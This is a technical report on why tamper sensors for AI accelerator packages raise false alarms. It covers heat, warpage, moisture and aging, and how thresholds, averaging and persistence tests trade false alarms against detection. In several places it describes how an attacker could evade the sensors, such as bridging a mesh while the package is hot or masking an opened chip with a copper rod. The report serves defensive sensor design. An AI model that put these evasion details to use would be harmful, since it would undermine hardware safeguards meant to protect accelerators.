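A bent package has a neutral axis, a layer that neither stretches nor shrinks. A trace at a distance y from it stretches by y ÷ R, where R is the bend radius. For y = 1 mm and R = 4 m, that is 250 parts per million. Stretching makes the wire both longer and thinner, which roughly doubles the effect on resistance, so the resistance changes by about 0.05%. A temperature change of 0.13 °C would change it by the same amount.

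A circuit that checks only whether current still passes does not need to correct for either effect. One that measures resistance has to allow for heat, and an attacker can exploit that allowance. If the system accepts any value from the cold resistance up to 31% above it, an attacker can bridge almost a quarter of the wire while the package is hot. This brings the resistance back down to its cold value, which the system accepts. Correcting for temperature closes most of this gap, provided that the correction uses the temperature of the wire itself.

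Bending shifts readings more when it changes the gap between a sensor's electrodes. For example, a capacitive sensor might have one electrode on the package and the other on a fixed plate 0.5 mm above it. If the package flattens and its centre moves 0.125 mm away from the plate, the capacitance there falls by 20%. If the sensor is at an edge that rises 0.125 mm towards the plate, the capacitance increases by a third. Electrodes bonded to opposite sides of a thin film avoid most of this change because they bend together.

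As the package flattens, the layer of thermal interface material under the lid gets thicker in some places and thinner in others, which changes how fast heat leaves the dies. That could disturb the warming-rate check that Toulemont and colleagues tried on microcontrollers, though they didn't test it on a large package.

A solder joint or trace with a hairline crack can open while the package is cold and domed, then close as it warms and flattens. A continuity mesh with such a crack would raise an alarm at a cold start and look intact an hour later, even though the crack is permanent. Seals must also withstand this movement. Ahmad and colleagues report that when TSMC put coolant in direct contact with the dies, it had to develop new sealants to hold the liquid in as the package warped.

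### Capacitive readings between 20 and 60 °C

The best published temperature data for a capacitive tamper sensor come from the enclosure that Garb and colleagues studied. The version they measured covers the top or bottom of a circuit board, not an accelerator package. Each of its 128 values can shift by 250 points in either direction before it falls in the wrong interval, and noise with a standard deviation of 129 points shifts about one in twenty values that far. Garb and colleagues say that 99.99% of the noise falls inside the interval, but that would require 3.9 standard deviations on each side, and the interval is 3.9 standard deviations wide in total.

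They then compared readings at 60 °C with a reference at 20 °C, after subtracting the average of each electrode group. Most values had moved up or down by as much as 700 points, which is enough to put a value well into the next interval. The largest shift was 1,500 points, which puts a value three intervals away. These shifts happened without anyone touching the enclosure, and repeating the measurement at 60 °C would not correct them.

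Smaller temperature rises can also put a value in the wrong interval. The table gives the chance of this for values that shift by 350, 700 and 1,500 points at 60 °C, assuming that each shift grows linearly with temperature from 20 °C and that the noise is normally distributed.

| Temperature | 350 points at 60 °C | 700 points at 60 °C | 1,500 points at 60 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 5% | 5% | 5% |
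| 25 °C | 7% | 11% | 31% |
| 30 °C | 11% | 28% | 83% |
| 40 °C | 28% | 78% | over 99% |
| 60 °C | 78% | over 99% | over 99% |

If "most" means 95% of the values and the shifts follow a normal curve, about half of the 128 values would be in the wrong interval at 60 °C, compared with six or seven at 20 °C. Garb and colleagues propose wider intervals and a purpose-built error-correcting code to cope with this.

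The sensitivity comes from measuring tiny differences between much larger capacitances. In their slides, Garb and colleagues show absolute capacitances of just over 30 picofarads, while one interval is 6.7 femtofarads. If heat changes one electrode's capacitance by about 0.02% more than another's, the difference between them moves by a full interval.

Subtracting the group average cannot undo a change of scale, because if every capacitance grows by 9%, the differences between them grow by 9% too. Such scaling probably caused part of the 1,500-point shift. Across 115 enclosures, the values had a standard deviation of 2,241 points, and the spread widened by 207 points, or about 9%, between 20 and 60 °C. Scaling of that size would move a typical value by 200 points and a value at the end of the scale by 900. The rest of the shift needs another cause, such as film that is slightly thicker or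 softer in some places.

A better measuring circuit would not help much, because the shifts are real changes in the enclosure. *Capacitive Multi-Channel Security Sensor IC for Tamper-Resistant Enclosures* (Ferres, Immler and colleagues, 2018) describes a chip for this kind of enclosure that can detect changes down to a noise limit of 460 attofarads, or 0.46 femtofarads. The shifts of 700 and 1,500 points are 9.4 and 20 femtofarads, which is 20 to 44 times that limit.

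Heat and drilling leave different patterns. A 300-micrometre drill hole widened the spread by 787 points, nearly four times as much as the heat did. The hole shifted a few groups of values a lot, while heat shifted nearly all of them a little. At 60 °C, a suitable decision rule can still use that difference to tell drilling from heat.

The measurements stop at 60 °C, just above the median temperature for a water-cooled H100 and far below the limits for memory and logic. Extending the straight line to 85 °C gives shifts of about 1,100 and 2,400 points, but no evidence supports the extension, which is especially doubtful if the film or its adhesive gets close to a glass transition. Garb and colleagues expect higher temperatures to cause larger offsets. An enclosure around a whole server tray might stay below 60 °C, but a sensor between the die and the cold plate often would not, and there are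 no public data for that position.

### Moisture

Humidity is the least studied of the three disturbances. Garb and colleagues say it affects their readings, but they measured only temperature. The estimates here use typical handbook values for polyimide, the insulating film in their enclosure, and show only the likely size of the effect.

Capacitance is proportional to the relative permittivity of the material between the electrodes. Water has a relative permittivity of about 80 and polyimide between 3 and 4, so a little absorbed water has a large effect. The permittivity of a typical polyimide film rises from about 3.0 in dry air to 3.8 in saturated air. A rise of 50 percentage points in relative humidity would increase every capacitance by about 13%.

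Even if the whole film absorbs water evenly, the water scales the readings in a way that the group average does not remove. A value one standard deviation from zero, at 2,241 points, moves by about 290 points and crosses into the next interval. About four in ten values would cross before any noise is added. Uneven absorption could be worse, because a humidity difference of one percentage point between the film under two electrodes would change the difference between their readings by more than ten intervals. The real imbalance is presumably much smaller, since the electrodes wind over the same area.

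Water also makes polymers swell. Polyimide expands by roughly 20 parts per million for each percentage point of humidity, so a 50-point rise expands it by about 0.1%. That is four times the strain from bending in the copper example, but it affects a capacitive sensor much less than the change in permittivity does. Mold compound and underfill swell too, which adds to the warpage.

The time moisture takes to diffuse through a polymer grows with the square of the distance. At a diffusivity of 10⁻¹² square metres per second, a reasonable order of magnitude, water gets through a 50-micrometre film in about 40 minutes and through 1 mm of epoxy in about 12 days. Garb and colleagues also describe a version that wraps the whole board and has copper layers to shield it from electric fields. Solid copper would keep water out everywhere except at the edges, and water entering there would take around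 three years to travel the first centimetre. The rim of such a film could respond to changes in humidity while its centre stayed at the moisture level it had in the factory, and this imbalance could last for years and look like drift.

Running the accelerator dries out the package. When a package at 53 °C warms air that was at 25 °C and 50% relative humidity, the relative humidity drops to about 11%. So the reading is likely to be farthest from its reference at the first start after shipping or a long shutdown, when the package is cold, damp and at its most bent. The package warms up within minutes, which also reduces the bend, but the moisture takes hours or weeks to leave. A package that comes off a truck at 5 °C into the same 25 °C air will also collect condensation, because the air's dew point is about 14 °C. Liquid water on an exposed electrode would change its capacitance far more than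 damp film does.

Package makers test in damp heat. Yip and colleagues kept packages at 110 °C and 85% relative humidity for 264 hours and checked them for cracks and separated layers. Their final designs passed, but the test would not have caught a sensor reading that shifted in the damp and recovered on drying.

### Why one thermometer is not enough

Correcting a reading for heat by measuring the temperature works only if the thermometer and the sensor are at the same temperature or differ by a constant amount.

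In a working server, a sensor trace and the thermometer used to correct its reading can be at different temperatures. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) reports temperatures from several GPU clusters during training. In air-cooled servers with eight H200 GPUs, those at the rear were up to 27% hotter than those at the front throughout the run. The two compute dies in AMD's MI250 package differed by 5 to 10 °C, which would cause an error of 2 to 4% in the reading of a copper trace if the thermometer were on one die and the trace over the other. The gap grew when the software divided the model into a longer pipeline of stages, so a customer can change the error by changing a training setting, and the designer cannot correct for it with a single measurement.

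Cooling hardware also changes the temperature gap between GPU and memory. Ahmad and colleagues report that Microsoft's etched channels cut the thermal resistance between GPU and coolant by 51 to 60%, but between memory and coolant by only 27 to 37%, because the memory still relied on a cold plate. A correction worked out for one cooling design would therefore be wrong for another.

Timing is a separate problem. A thermometer on the circuit board follows the temperature of the die with a lag. If the lag behaves like a simple time constant τ and the load swings with a period T, the thermometer registers only the fraction

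1 ÷ √(1 + (2πτ ÷ T)²)

of the swing. With a lag of 30 seconds and a swing every 5 seconds, that is less than 3%. Suppose a copper trace near the die goes up and down by 10 °C. The thermometer moves by about a quarter of a degree and the correction removes almost nothing, while the trace's resistance swings by nearly 2% on either side of its average. A threshold of 1% that looked generous in a steady test would be crossed in almost every training iteration.

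Start-up is worse because the errors build up. If the package warms by 1 °C per second, the same thermometer is 19 °C behind after half a minute, which corresponds to a 7% error in resistance. When the job stops, the error changes sign because the trace cools almost immediately while the thermometer still reads hot. The correction then makes a normal reading too low.

Moving the thermometer next to the sensor removes most, but not all, of the lag. Garb and colleagues' circuit needs about 50 milliseconds to measure the whole enclosure, and the chip from Ferres and colleagues needs 19.7. Those times are short for an enclosure on a circuit board, but a die could cool by several degrees in 10 milliseconds, so the first and last values of a single scan would be measured at different temperatures.

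Load swings also affect delay sensors by directly changing the supply voltage, which a thermometer cannot correct for. Choukse and colleagues note that data-center GPUs may exceed their rated power for around 50 milliseconds, with a peak each time the work resumes. The sensor would have to distinguish the resulting voltage dip from the effect of a physical alteration.

All of these errors change with the workload, and a synchronous training job puts the same workload on every accelerator at once. A correction that fails on one package in the job is therefore likely to fail on thousands of others within the same second.

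## How years of use change or break the sensor

The shifts caused by heat, bending and moisture fade once conditions return to normal. Years of use also cause permanent changes. Wires crack, layers separate, thermal interface material moves or oxidizes, and transistors slow down. The evidence on these changes comes from memory packages, power chips, FPGAs and individual materials, not from accelerators.

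Most reliability tests use much looser limits than a tamper sensor would. *The Effect of Micro-Alloying and Surface Finishes on the Thermal Cycling Reliability* cites an industry standard under which a solder joint has failed once its resistance rises by more than 1,000 ohms. For the copper-lined holes that link the layers of a circuit board, *A Life Prediction Model of Multilayered PTH Based on Fatigue Mechanism* reports that published failure limits range from a 10% to a 100% rise in resistance, and it does not count a rise of up to 5% as a failure. A mesh with a 1% threshold could therefore raise an alarm over a part that passed its reliability tests.

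### Cracked wires and joints

Repeated stretching and bending make metal crack, a process called fatigue. *An Overview of Substrate Copper Trace Crack* (Yu, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports tests at the memory maker Micron that cycled packages between −65 and 150 °C. After 1,000 cycles, copper traces 20 micrometres wide had cracked at the edge of the bottom die, while traces 30 micrometres wide from another supplier had not. Width may be only part of the reason, because the copper in the narrower traces was also less tough.

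The polymer around a trace usually cracks before the copper does. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, strain in the copper built up to four times faster once the coating above it had broken. Their electrical tests detected broken copper but could not detect cracks in the polymer. A continuity mesh would probably also give normal readings while only the polymer was cracked, then show an open circuit when the copper broke.

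A mesh needs closely spaced wires to detect a fine drill, and these are usually narrow. In the same simulations, a 15-micrometre trace had 27% more permanent strain than a 25-micrometre one. However, narrow wires can survive with the right materials and layout. *A Review of Polymer Dielectrics for Redistribution Layers* describes an interposer from Shinko Electric, with lines 2 micrometres wide and 2 micrometres apart, that withstood 1,000 thermal cycles.

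Adding a mesh can make cracks more likely. *Test Structure Design for Defect Detection during Active Thermal Cycling* (Florea, Simon and colleagues, 2022) describes wear sensors built into power transistors at Infineon. The team decided against running a wire back and forth across the whole active area because the extra metal would make the surrounding insulation crack sooner. Short lines near the hottest spots were enough to detect wear, but a tamper mesh has to cover the whole area it protects. Cracked insulation also causes a different fault from cracked copper, since it can let two wires touch and short-circuit. The hot spots in these transistors exceeded 280 °C, so the problem is presumably milder on an accelerator.

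Joints often change gradually before they fail. *Failure Mechanisms of Cu–Cu Bumps under Thermal Cycling* (Shie, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) found many cracks in copper bumps after 1,000 cycles, yet the resistance of the bumps at the chip's corners had changed by less than 20%. *A Model of BGA Thermal Fatigue Life Prediction Considering Load Sequence Effects* reports that resistance in chains of solder balls rose slowly and steadily early in the test, and that many cracks appeared later, especially at the corners. A sensor that measures resistance would register this wear long before the connection stopped working, and could report it as tampering.

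### Separated layers and aging materials

Delamination is the separation of two bonded layers, often after repeated temperature changes have stressed the bond. In an abstract in *Abstracts of the 2024 50th Annual NATAS Conference*, Kaysar Rahim of Northrop Grumman describes how delamination between the die and underfill spreads to neighbouring solder bumps and fatigues them too. A mesh reading may stay normal until one of those bumps breaks.

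A capacitive sensor would react much earlier. If a film 50 micrometres thick, with a relative permittivity of 3.4, separates from one electrode and leaves an air gap of 1 micrometre, the capacitance over the separated area drops by about 6%. If only 1% of the electrode's area separates, its total capacitance drops by 0.06%, enough to move a reading in Garb and colleagues' enclosure by about three intervals. Failure of the lid adhesive would have a similar effect on a sensor with an electrode in the lid. With a gap of 0.5 mm, a lid that lifts by 5 micrometres reduces the capacitance by 1%, and many intrusions would also begin by lifting the lid.

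The thermal interface material under the lid can crack, or the moving surfaces can gradually pump it out of the gap. *Review of Graphene-based Thermal Polymer Nanocomposites* (2020) attributes both to the expansion, contraction and warping of devices that alternate between high and low power, as accelerators do thousands of times a day in training. Some materials also degrade chemically. In *An anti-leakage liquid metal thermal interface material*, the thermal resistance of a liquid-metal sheet rose from 0.041 to 0.216 cm²·K/W after 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% relative humidity, largely through oxidation. That increase would make an 8 cm² die drawing 700 W about 15 °C hotter. A running accelerator is much drier than the test chamber, so its interface should degrade more slowly.

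In a warming-rate check like the one Toulemont and colleagues tried, this damage looks similar to an intrusion from the back of the package, because both restrict heat flow and make the die warm faster. Electrical sensors may not detect the damage. *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers* (2026) cites cycling tests of power modules in which delamination raised the thermal resistance but might not have appeared in the electrical waveforms.

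Polymers also change while they remain bonded. Heat and oxygen slowly make epoxy stiffer and more brittle, and can alter its permittivity. A capacitive sensor that compares electrodes can magnify this change. If the permittivity of the film in Garb and colleagues' enclosure drifted by 1% over several years, and the film under one electrode aged 2% faster than the film under another, their capacitances would differ by an extra 0.02%, which would move the reading by a full interval.

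Corrosion requires moisture, and a voltage between neighbouring wires speeds it up. It can gradually thin a wire, or dissolved metal can move across the gap and form a filament that suddenly connects two wires. The filament may then burn away, which makes the fault intermittent. Thinning raises resistance more in small wires. Losing 0.1 micrometres from the top and each side raises the resistance of a wire 2 micrometres wide and 2 micrometres thick by 17%, compared with 0.9% for a wire 100 micrometres wide and 15 micrometres thick.

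Heavy currents push metal atoms along a wire, an effect called electromigration, until gaps form. *Investigation on Electromigration-Induced Failure and Reservoir Effect in AlCu Interconnects* reports that the resistance of aluminium-copper lines at 225 °C changed slowly at first, jumped once a gap had grown large enough, and then rose steadily. Better construction can limit the rise in resistance. In Amkor tests reported in *An Embedded Trace Redistribution Layer with Rounded-Bottom Cu Geometry and Ti Capping* (Do, Ju and colleagues, 2026), package wiring with a titanium cap gained less than 10% in resistance over 4,000 hours.

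Electromigration should hardly matter in a mesh because the mesh carries so little current. It matters more for a sensor like the one Monfared and colleagues tested, which detects tampering through the impedance of the power network. An accelerator that uses 1,020 W at about 0.8 V draws nearly 1,300 amperes through that network, so wear in the power connections could gradually change the sensor's reading.

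### Transistors that slow down

Two effects cause most of the slowdown in transistors. In bias temperature instability, charge builds up in and around the thin insulating layer under the gate while the transistor is on, so it needs a higher voltage to switch. Part of this shift reverses when the transistor is off. In hot-carrier injection, fast-moving charges enter the same layer during switching and mostly stay there. Both effects age the whole of a delay sensor, which is made entirely of transistors, but only the measuring circuit of a mesh or capacitive sensor.

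Even that circuit can disturb a mesh reading. Dhyani, Avraham and colleagues (2026), in *Cross Comparison Between Thermal Cycling and High Temperature Stress*, measured the path through 39 pins of an FPGA. After about 250 hours at 80–120 °C, the resistance had risen smoothly by an amount they consider consistent with an increase of 0.5 to 1 ohm in the pin's driver. For a 50-ohm mesh measured through such a pin, that would be a drift of 1–2%. Using separate wires to carry the current and sense the voltage removes most of this error.

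*NonSense* (Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of aging in circuits used as tamper sensors. The researchers kept one FPGA board at 85 °C under heavy load, with its core supply at 1.2 volts instead of the nominal 1.0. They measured the sensors twelve times between 0 and 535 hours, each time at 25 °C after a rest of about an hour.

One sensor, a ring oscillator, sends a signal around a loop of gates. Its frequency fell 2.6%, from 202.3 to 197 MHz. The other was a delay sensor, and the number of logic elements, or taps, that its signal passed fell 44%, from 58.0 to 32.4. More than three-quarters of each drop came in the first 100 hours.

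Slowing every tap by 2.6% would lower the count by only about 1.5 taps, so it is unclear why the count fell by 44%. Cetin and colleagues attribute the fall to slower travel along the chain, but the count also depends on the timing between the clock that launches the signal and the clock that samples it. A shift in that timing could explain much of the difference. If so, the 44% reflects this circuit more than transistor aging.

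These results do not predict an accelerator's drift, which could be smaller or larger than the FPGA's. They come from a single board, and the raised temperature and voltage sped up its aging by an unknown factor. The FPGA uses a 28-nanometre process, several generations older than a current accelerator's, and its transistors have a different structure. A capacitive film or copper mesh would age mainly through its materials and joints. An accelerator also runs for tens of thousands of hours. Its drift would probably still be fast at first and slower later, as the FPGA's was, because simulations of a different sensor show the same pattern.

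### From slower transistors to false alarms

Those simulations come from two studies led by researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Their sensor also measures delay, using 52 buffers, simple gates that each delay a signal slightly. Storage elements on the last 43 buffers record the signal's position, and the sensor's reading is the average position over several clock cycles. In a new chip, the signal reaches position 31 at 1.2 volts and 27 °C, but only position 17 at 1.0 volts and 85 °C.

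*Detecting Failures and Attacks via Digital Sensors* (Anik, Danger and colleagues, 2021) simulated seven years of aging in a digital sensor built in a 45-nanometre process. At 1.2 volts and 95 °C, the sensor's reading fell from 19 to 14.5, dropping about 7.8% a year for the first two years and 1.8% a year after that. The sensor raised an alarm when its reading was below 17, and an alarm counted as correct if a small encryption circuit beside the sensor failed under the same conditions. The sensor was right in 99.17% of 3,381 combinations of voltage and temperature when new, and in at least 98.43% at every later age.

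The sensor stayed accurate because the encryption circuit aged as well. At 1.2 volts, the highest temperature at which that circuit worked fell from 105 to 86 °C over seven years. The sensor raised more alarms as it aged, but most of the extra alarms were correct because the circuit also failed more often.

The second study, *Reducing Aging Impacts in Digital Sensors via Run-time Calibration* (Anik, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues, 2022), used the same design but judged its readings against a fixed band of 17 to 27, defined on a new chip. The results were far worse. At 1.2 volts and 90 °C, the reading fell from 18.5 to 16.5 within six months, low enough to raise a false alarm. The overall false-alarm rate reached 21.88% after two years and 36.93% after seven. Missed alarms also rose, to 22.85% after seven years, because aging lowered some abnormally high readings back into the band.

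These percentages describe a grid of simulated conditions from −10 to 130 °C and 0.75 to 1.4 volts, much of it far outside normal operation. They cannot be converted to FIT. But the second study is the better guide for tamper detection, because a tamper sensor also compares its readings with a reference from a new device. A drilling alarm is still false if aging in the protected circuit caused it.

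To correct the drift, Anik and colleagues added a second, identical sensor that is almost always off. Once a month it runs for eight clock cycles alongside the main sensor. Since it has hardly aged, the difference between the two readings shows how far the main sensor has drifted. The system adds that difference to every main reading for the next month. Averaged over seven years and five simulated pairs of sensors, false alarms fell from 27.5% to 4.4% and missed alarms from 17.8% to 5.2%. A version that also used a simple statistical model of earlier readings cut missed alarms to 2.8%, with false alarms at 4.7%.

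The correction is imperfect because aging changes the reading by slightly different amounts at different voltages and temperatures. A difference measured under one set of conditions was sometimes wrong for others, and the error rates rose briefly in months such as the 33rd and 40th. The group built its sensor on an FPGA but varied only the clock frequency there, so the correction has not been shown to work on aged hardware.

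A rarely used reference sensor helps only with wear that comes from use. Keeping it switched off protects its transistors, but it sits in the same package as the main sensor and goes through the same heat, bending and moisture. If underfill separates beneath both sensors, both readings may shift, and the difference between them will not reveal the separation. A spare mesh beside the main one would go through the same thermal cycles even if it never carried current.

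### When to enroll

Transistors drift fastest at first, so the manufacturer can reduce the problem by running the part for a while before recording its reference. The ring oscillator that Cetin and colleagues tested gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Its slowdown fits a curve that grows with time to the power 0.15 and never becomes completely flat. The first 100 hours account for more than three-quarters of the drift in the 535-hour test, but they would account for a smaller share over a longer life.

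The table applies the same curve to five years of continuous use. An equivalent hour is one hour under normal conditions. Each hour on the test bench counts as more equivalent hours when the part runs hotter and at a higher voltage.

| Equivalent hours before enrollment | Five-year drift already past | Drift still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 43% |
| 5,000 | 72% | 28% |
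| 10,000 | 80% | 20% |

Suppose a sensor would drift by 3% in five years and its threshold is 1%. To keep the remaining drift within the threshold, the manufacturer has to age the part by the equivalent of about 2,900 hours, or four months, of normal use before enrollment. Even then, drift alone would reach the threshold by the end of the five years, leaving no margin for noise or heat. Stabilizing the part reduces the problem but probably has to be combined with a correction in service.

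The sensor should rest before enrollment. Transistors partly recover when the stress stops, so a reference recorded straight after a hot run may be too low, and the reading would then rise during shipping. Enrollment should also come after workers have soldered the package to its board and fitted its cooler, and after at least one thermal cycle. In *Degradation of Carbon Nanotube Array Thermal Interface Materials through Thermal Aging*, the thermal resistance of one type of interface rose from 50.1 to 57.6 K·mm²/W in the first cycle, then showed no consistent rise over the rest of the 500, so a reference recorded before that cycle would have been wrong for the life of the part.

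Another type in the same study got worse throughout, from 29.8 to 42.8 K·mm²/W. Delaying enrollment does not help with that kind of wear, or with fatigue and corrosion. A long delay also weakens security, because the sensor cannot detect an intrusion that happened before its reference was recorded. The manufacturer would have to guard the parts until enrollment.

### Checking the sensor before believing it

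A failed sensor can produce a reading that looks like an extreme event. In the test by Cetin and colleagues, the FPGA's built-in temperature channel read 30.5 °C on the fresh device and 36.5 °C after 14 hours of stress, although the chamber was at 25 °C for both measurements. From 36 hours until the last recorded measurement at 237 hours, the channel returned zero, which the chip's formula converts to −273.15 °C. The cause of this failure is unknown. The earlier rise may have been sensor drift or real warming of the die, but there was no independent thermometer to show which.

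Both faults would matter to a sensor that uses temperature to correct its reading. If the correction for a copper mesh accepted a reading of −273 °C, it would calculate a negative resistance for the wire, and an intact mesh would look badly damaged. The earlier error of up to 6 °C would be harder to notice, because 36.5 °C is a believable temperature. A 6 °C error would shift the corrected resistance by about 2.3%, enough to cross a 1% threshold.

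Cetin and colleagues recommend independent checks for invalid readings and stalled measurements. A simple check rejects physically impossible temperatures, changes too fast for the package, and values that never vary. Comparing two thermometers would catch a wrong but believable reading, provided they don't share a converter. The measuring circuit can also read a fixed resistor or capacitor of known value before each scan. If that reading is wrong, the fault is probably in the circuit. An attacker could disable a thermometer, so a failed check still needs a response, but it shouldn't count as proof of an intrusion.

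Cracked joints need a different check because they can open and close many times before they fail completely. Dhyani and colleagues cite earlier work in which cracked solder joints caused resistance spikes lasting only microseconds. They saw no spikes in their own test, even after 300 cycles between 80 and 140 °C, and conclude that the joints were intact. Brief spikes therefore suggest a crack, while smooth drift suggests aging transistors or slowly changing materials. The distinction is not perfect, because resistance in the cycling test rose smoothly but depended on temperature in a way more typical of package damage.

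A mesh circuit that takes occasional samples will miss most of these spikes and catch a few by chance. Suppose a cracked joint opens for 10 microseconds once a second, and the circuit takes an instantaneous sample every 50 milliseconds. Each sample has a one in 100,000 chance of catching the joint open. The circuit takes about 1.7 million samples a day, so around 17 of them would catch it open. If a single open reading triggered a lockout, the package would typically lock within an hour or two.

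Reliability engineers already allow for such faults. The solder study that cites the 1,000-ohm limit counts a joint as failed only when five readings in a row exceed it. That rule would filter out almost all of these microsecond openings, but not a crack that stays open for an hour after every cold start.

A record of past faults can help distinguish a fatigue crack from tampering. The system can store the time, temperature and workload of each brief open circuit in memory that survives a power cut and the erasure of keys. Openings that cluster at cold starts and become more frequent over several months suggest a growing crack. A wire that opens and stays open with no earlier faults is more suspicious, though fatigue can cause that too. *Modern Trends in Microelectronics Packaging Reliability Testing* describes a built-in test that detects such high-resistance faults in the solder joints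 of a running FPGA. A similar test on a tamper mesh would let the operator replace a package during planned maintenance, before its sensor locks it.

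## Choosing what to measure, where to set thresholds and how to combine sensors

Even a working sensor raises false alarms if its ordinary readings come close to the threshold. The best protection is to measure something that tampering changes far more than noise, heat or wear does. The threshold can then be far from both the intact and the tampered readings.

### How far tampering moves a reading

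The warming rate of a microcontroller at power-up meets this requirement fairly well. In *Using Embedded Temperature Sensors to Detect Package Tampering*, a team from the University of Montpellier and the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI measured this rate in six chips over 25 power-ups each, first intact and then opened from the back. The table gives the average rates.

| Chip | Intact (°C/s) | Standard deviation when intact | Opened (°C/s) | Gap, in standard deviations |
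|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.40 | 0.125 | 7.47 | 49 |
| AB | 1.61 | 0.147 | 5.89 | 29 |
| AC | 1.64 | 0.112 | 5.64 | 36 |
| AG | 2.10 | 0.195 | 4.10 | 10 |
| AE | 2.97 | 0.175 | 5.82 | 16 |
| AF | 3.10 | 0.453 | 5.66 | 6 |

The team set its three-standard-deviation range separately for each of the six chips because a shared limit would either miss the opening of chip AG or raise false alarms on chip AF. AG warmed at 4.10 °C per second when opened, but AF can reach 4.46 °C per second in normal use while intact.

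The warming rate depends on how easily heat leaves the chip, so room temperature should hardly affect it. When the Montpellier team put an intact chip in a climate chamber and took 20 readings each at 15 and 45 °C, the rate averaged 1.7 at both temperatures. An opened chip's rate didn't change either. A five-day test between 20 and 25 °C had suggested that the rate fell by 0.01 per degree, which would have meant a drop of 0.3 between 15 and 45 °C. The team tested only one chip of each kind and did not test aging, although wear in the thermal interface material can mimic an opened back.

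A hot restart could also cause a false alarm. In one attempt to defeat the check, the team warmed opened chips with an air gun just before power-up. If they warmed a chip too much, it cooled during the 300-millisecond measurement and its warming rate was negative, far outside the permitted range. An intact accelerator that restarts seconds after a heavy job is also hotter than its surroundings and could presumably fail the check in the same way. The system would have to wait for the package to cool or skip the check after a short interruption, but skipping it would give an attacker a way around it.

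Under a normal distribution, the three-standard-deviation rule flags 0.27% of intact parts, so every restart of 100,000 devices would produce about 270 false alarms. A range of five standard deviations would produce about one false alarm every 17 restarts of the whole fleet and still catch all six openings. But the wider range helps an attacker who disguises the damage. For the opened chip AA with a 27 mm copper rod pressed against it to carry heat away, the team calculated a 7% chance that a reading would pass as intact under the three-standard-deviation rule. The same data give a 61% chance with the five-standard-deviation range.

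### Thresholds for frequent checks

A sensor that must detect drilling while the machine is running takes readings continuously, and each reading could trigger a false alarm. The table shows the threshold, in standard deviations, needed for a fleet of 100,000 devices if the readings are independent and the noise is normally distributed. One false alarm a month across the fleet corresponds to the 14 FIT limit from the cost estimates.

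| Checks per device | One false alarm a year in the fleet | One a month |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| One a day | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| One a minute | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| One a second | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Twenty a second | 7.7 | 7.4 |

At one check a second, the fleet makes 3.2 trillion checks a year. To limit false alarms to one a year, the chance of a false alarm per check must be about 3 in 10 trillion, which requires a threshold near 7.3 standard deviations. The normal curve falls so steeply that moving from monthly checks to one a second raises the threshold by only 2.4 standard deviations. If tampering moves the reading by 20 or 30 standard deviations, this increase would seem to make it little harder to detect.

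The same steepness makes the calculation sensitive to errors in the estimated standard deviation. Twenty-five readings give that estimate only to within about 14%. If it is 14% too low, the real threshold is 6.2 standard deviations and the fleet gets about 1,300 false alarms a year. Estimating the standard deviation to within 1% takes about 5,000 readings per device.

Real noise also produces extreme values more often than a normal curve predicts. Suppose the noise doubles for one reading in a million, perhaps while a coolant pump starts. Those readings alone would cause around 800 false alarms a year across the fleet. An engineer would probably not notice the problem on the bench, because a single test device taking one reading a second would produce one of these noisier readings only every 12 days, and that reading would almost never cross the threshold.

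Readings taken a second apart are also not independent, because a hot spell can hold a reading away from its reference for hours. If heat has already moved the reading four standard deviations towards a threshold of 7.3, noise has to add only another 3.3 to cross it, which happens about once every half hour. The threshold therefore has to cover the largest shift that heat, moisture and wear can cause, plus an allowance for noise. For most of the sensors in the earlier sections, the allowance for shifts would be larger than the allowance for noise.

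### Waiting and averaging

A persistence test raises the alarm only after several readings in a row cross the threshold. If the readings are independent, five in a row beyond three standard deviations would happen by chance about once every two years in a fleet of 100,000 devices checked every second. The threshold can then be three standard deviations instead of 7.3, so the sensor can detect much smaller intrusions, but the alarm comes at least five seconds after the intrusion starts.

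Correlation between readings also makes this calculation wrong. If each reading over the threshold had a 50% chance of being followed by another, each device would produce five in a row about every three hours. The waiting time has to be longer than the disturbance. That is easy for a cracked joint that opens for microseconds, but a package can take minutes to warm up, and an attacker may need less time than that.

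Different faults can have different waiting times. A broken wire produces a large, unambiguous change, so the system could respond after three scans, or about 0.15 seconds at 50 milliseconds a scan. It could wait for a minute of confirmation before responding to a small shift in capacitance.

Averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of readings. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes a capacitive cover whose measurements follow this rule closely. A single scan took 38 milliseconds and had noise of 130 points. Averaging ten scans cut the noise to 39 points but took 384 milliseconds, and averaging 20 cut it to 29 points in 768 milliseconds. Going from ten scans to 20 doubled the delay but removed only another ten points. The designers chose ten scans for start-up.

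The Montpellier team estimated how well the warming-rate check would work with a temperature sensor accurate to 0.45 °C instead of 1.5 °C, an improvement equivalent to averaging about 11 readings. The chance that a 9 mm copper rod would hide the opening of chip AA fell from 52% to zero, but for chip AB it fell only from 91% to 69%. The rod happened to restore AB's original warming rate almost exactly, so a more precise sensor had little difference to detect.

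Averaging does nothing about a shift that all the readings share, such as one caused by heat.

### One cover, four checks

Immler and colleagues built a 140 mm square cover, and Garb and colleagues later reanalysed its temperature data. The design handles shared shifts mainly by comparing one part of the cover with another.

The circuit drives two neighbouring electrodes with 33.3-kilohertz sine waves of equal amplitude and opposite phase. An electrode in the other layer crosses both and picks up a current from each. The two currents cancel except for a remainder proportional to the difference between the two capacitances. Each capacitance is about 50 picofarads, and the difference is at most 0.132 picofarads. If the insulating film warms and every capacitance rises by 1%, each one changes by about 38,000 points on the circuit's scale, but the difference changes by at most 100.

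Cancellation can also hide damage. The team first drilled a 0.3 mm hole that cut one electrode of a pair, and readings in that group moved by more than 10,000 points. They then widened the hole to 0.33 mm, which cut the other electrode in nearly the same place, and the shift fell to just under 4,000 points. A shift of that size is still easy to detect, but a more careful attacker might cause a smaller one.

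The cover therefore has several other checks, which run continuously once the device is on:

- A continuity test looks for broken or short-circuited electrodes.
- A limit on total change compares each capacitance difference with its value at power-up.
- A limit on the rate of change compares it with the previous scan.
- A fourth check measures the full capacitance at each of the 256 crossings and raises an alarm if any of them is more than 15% from the current average.

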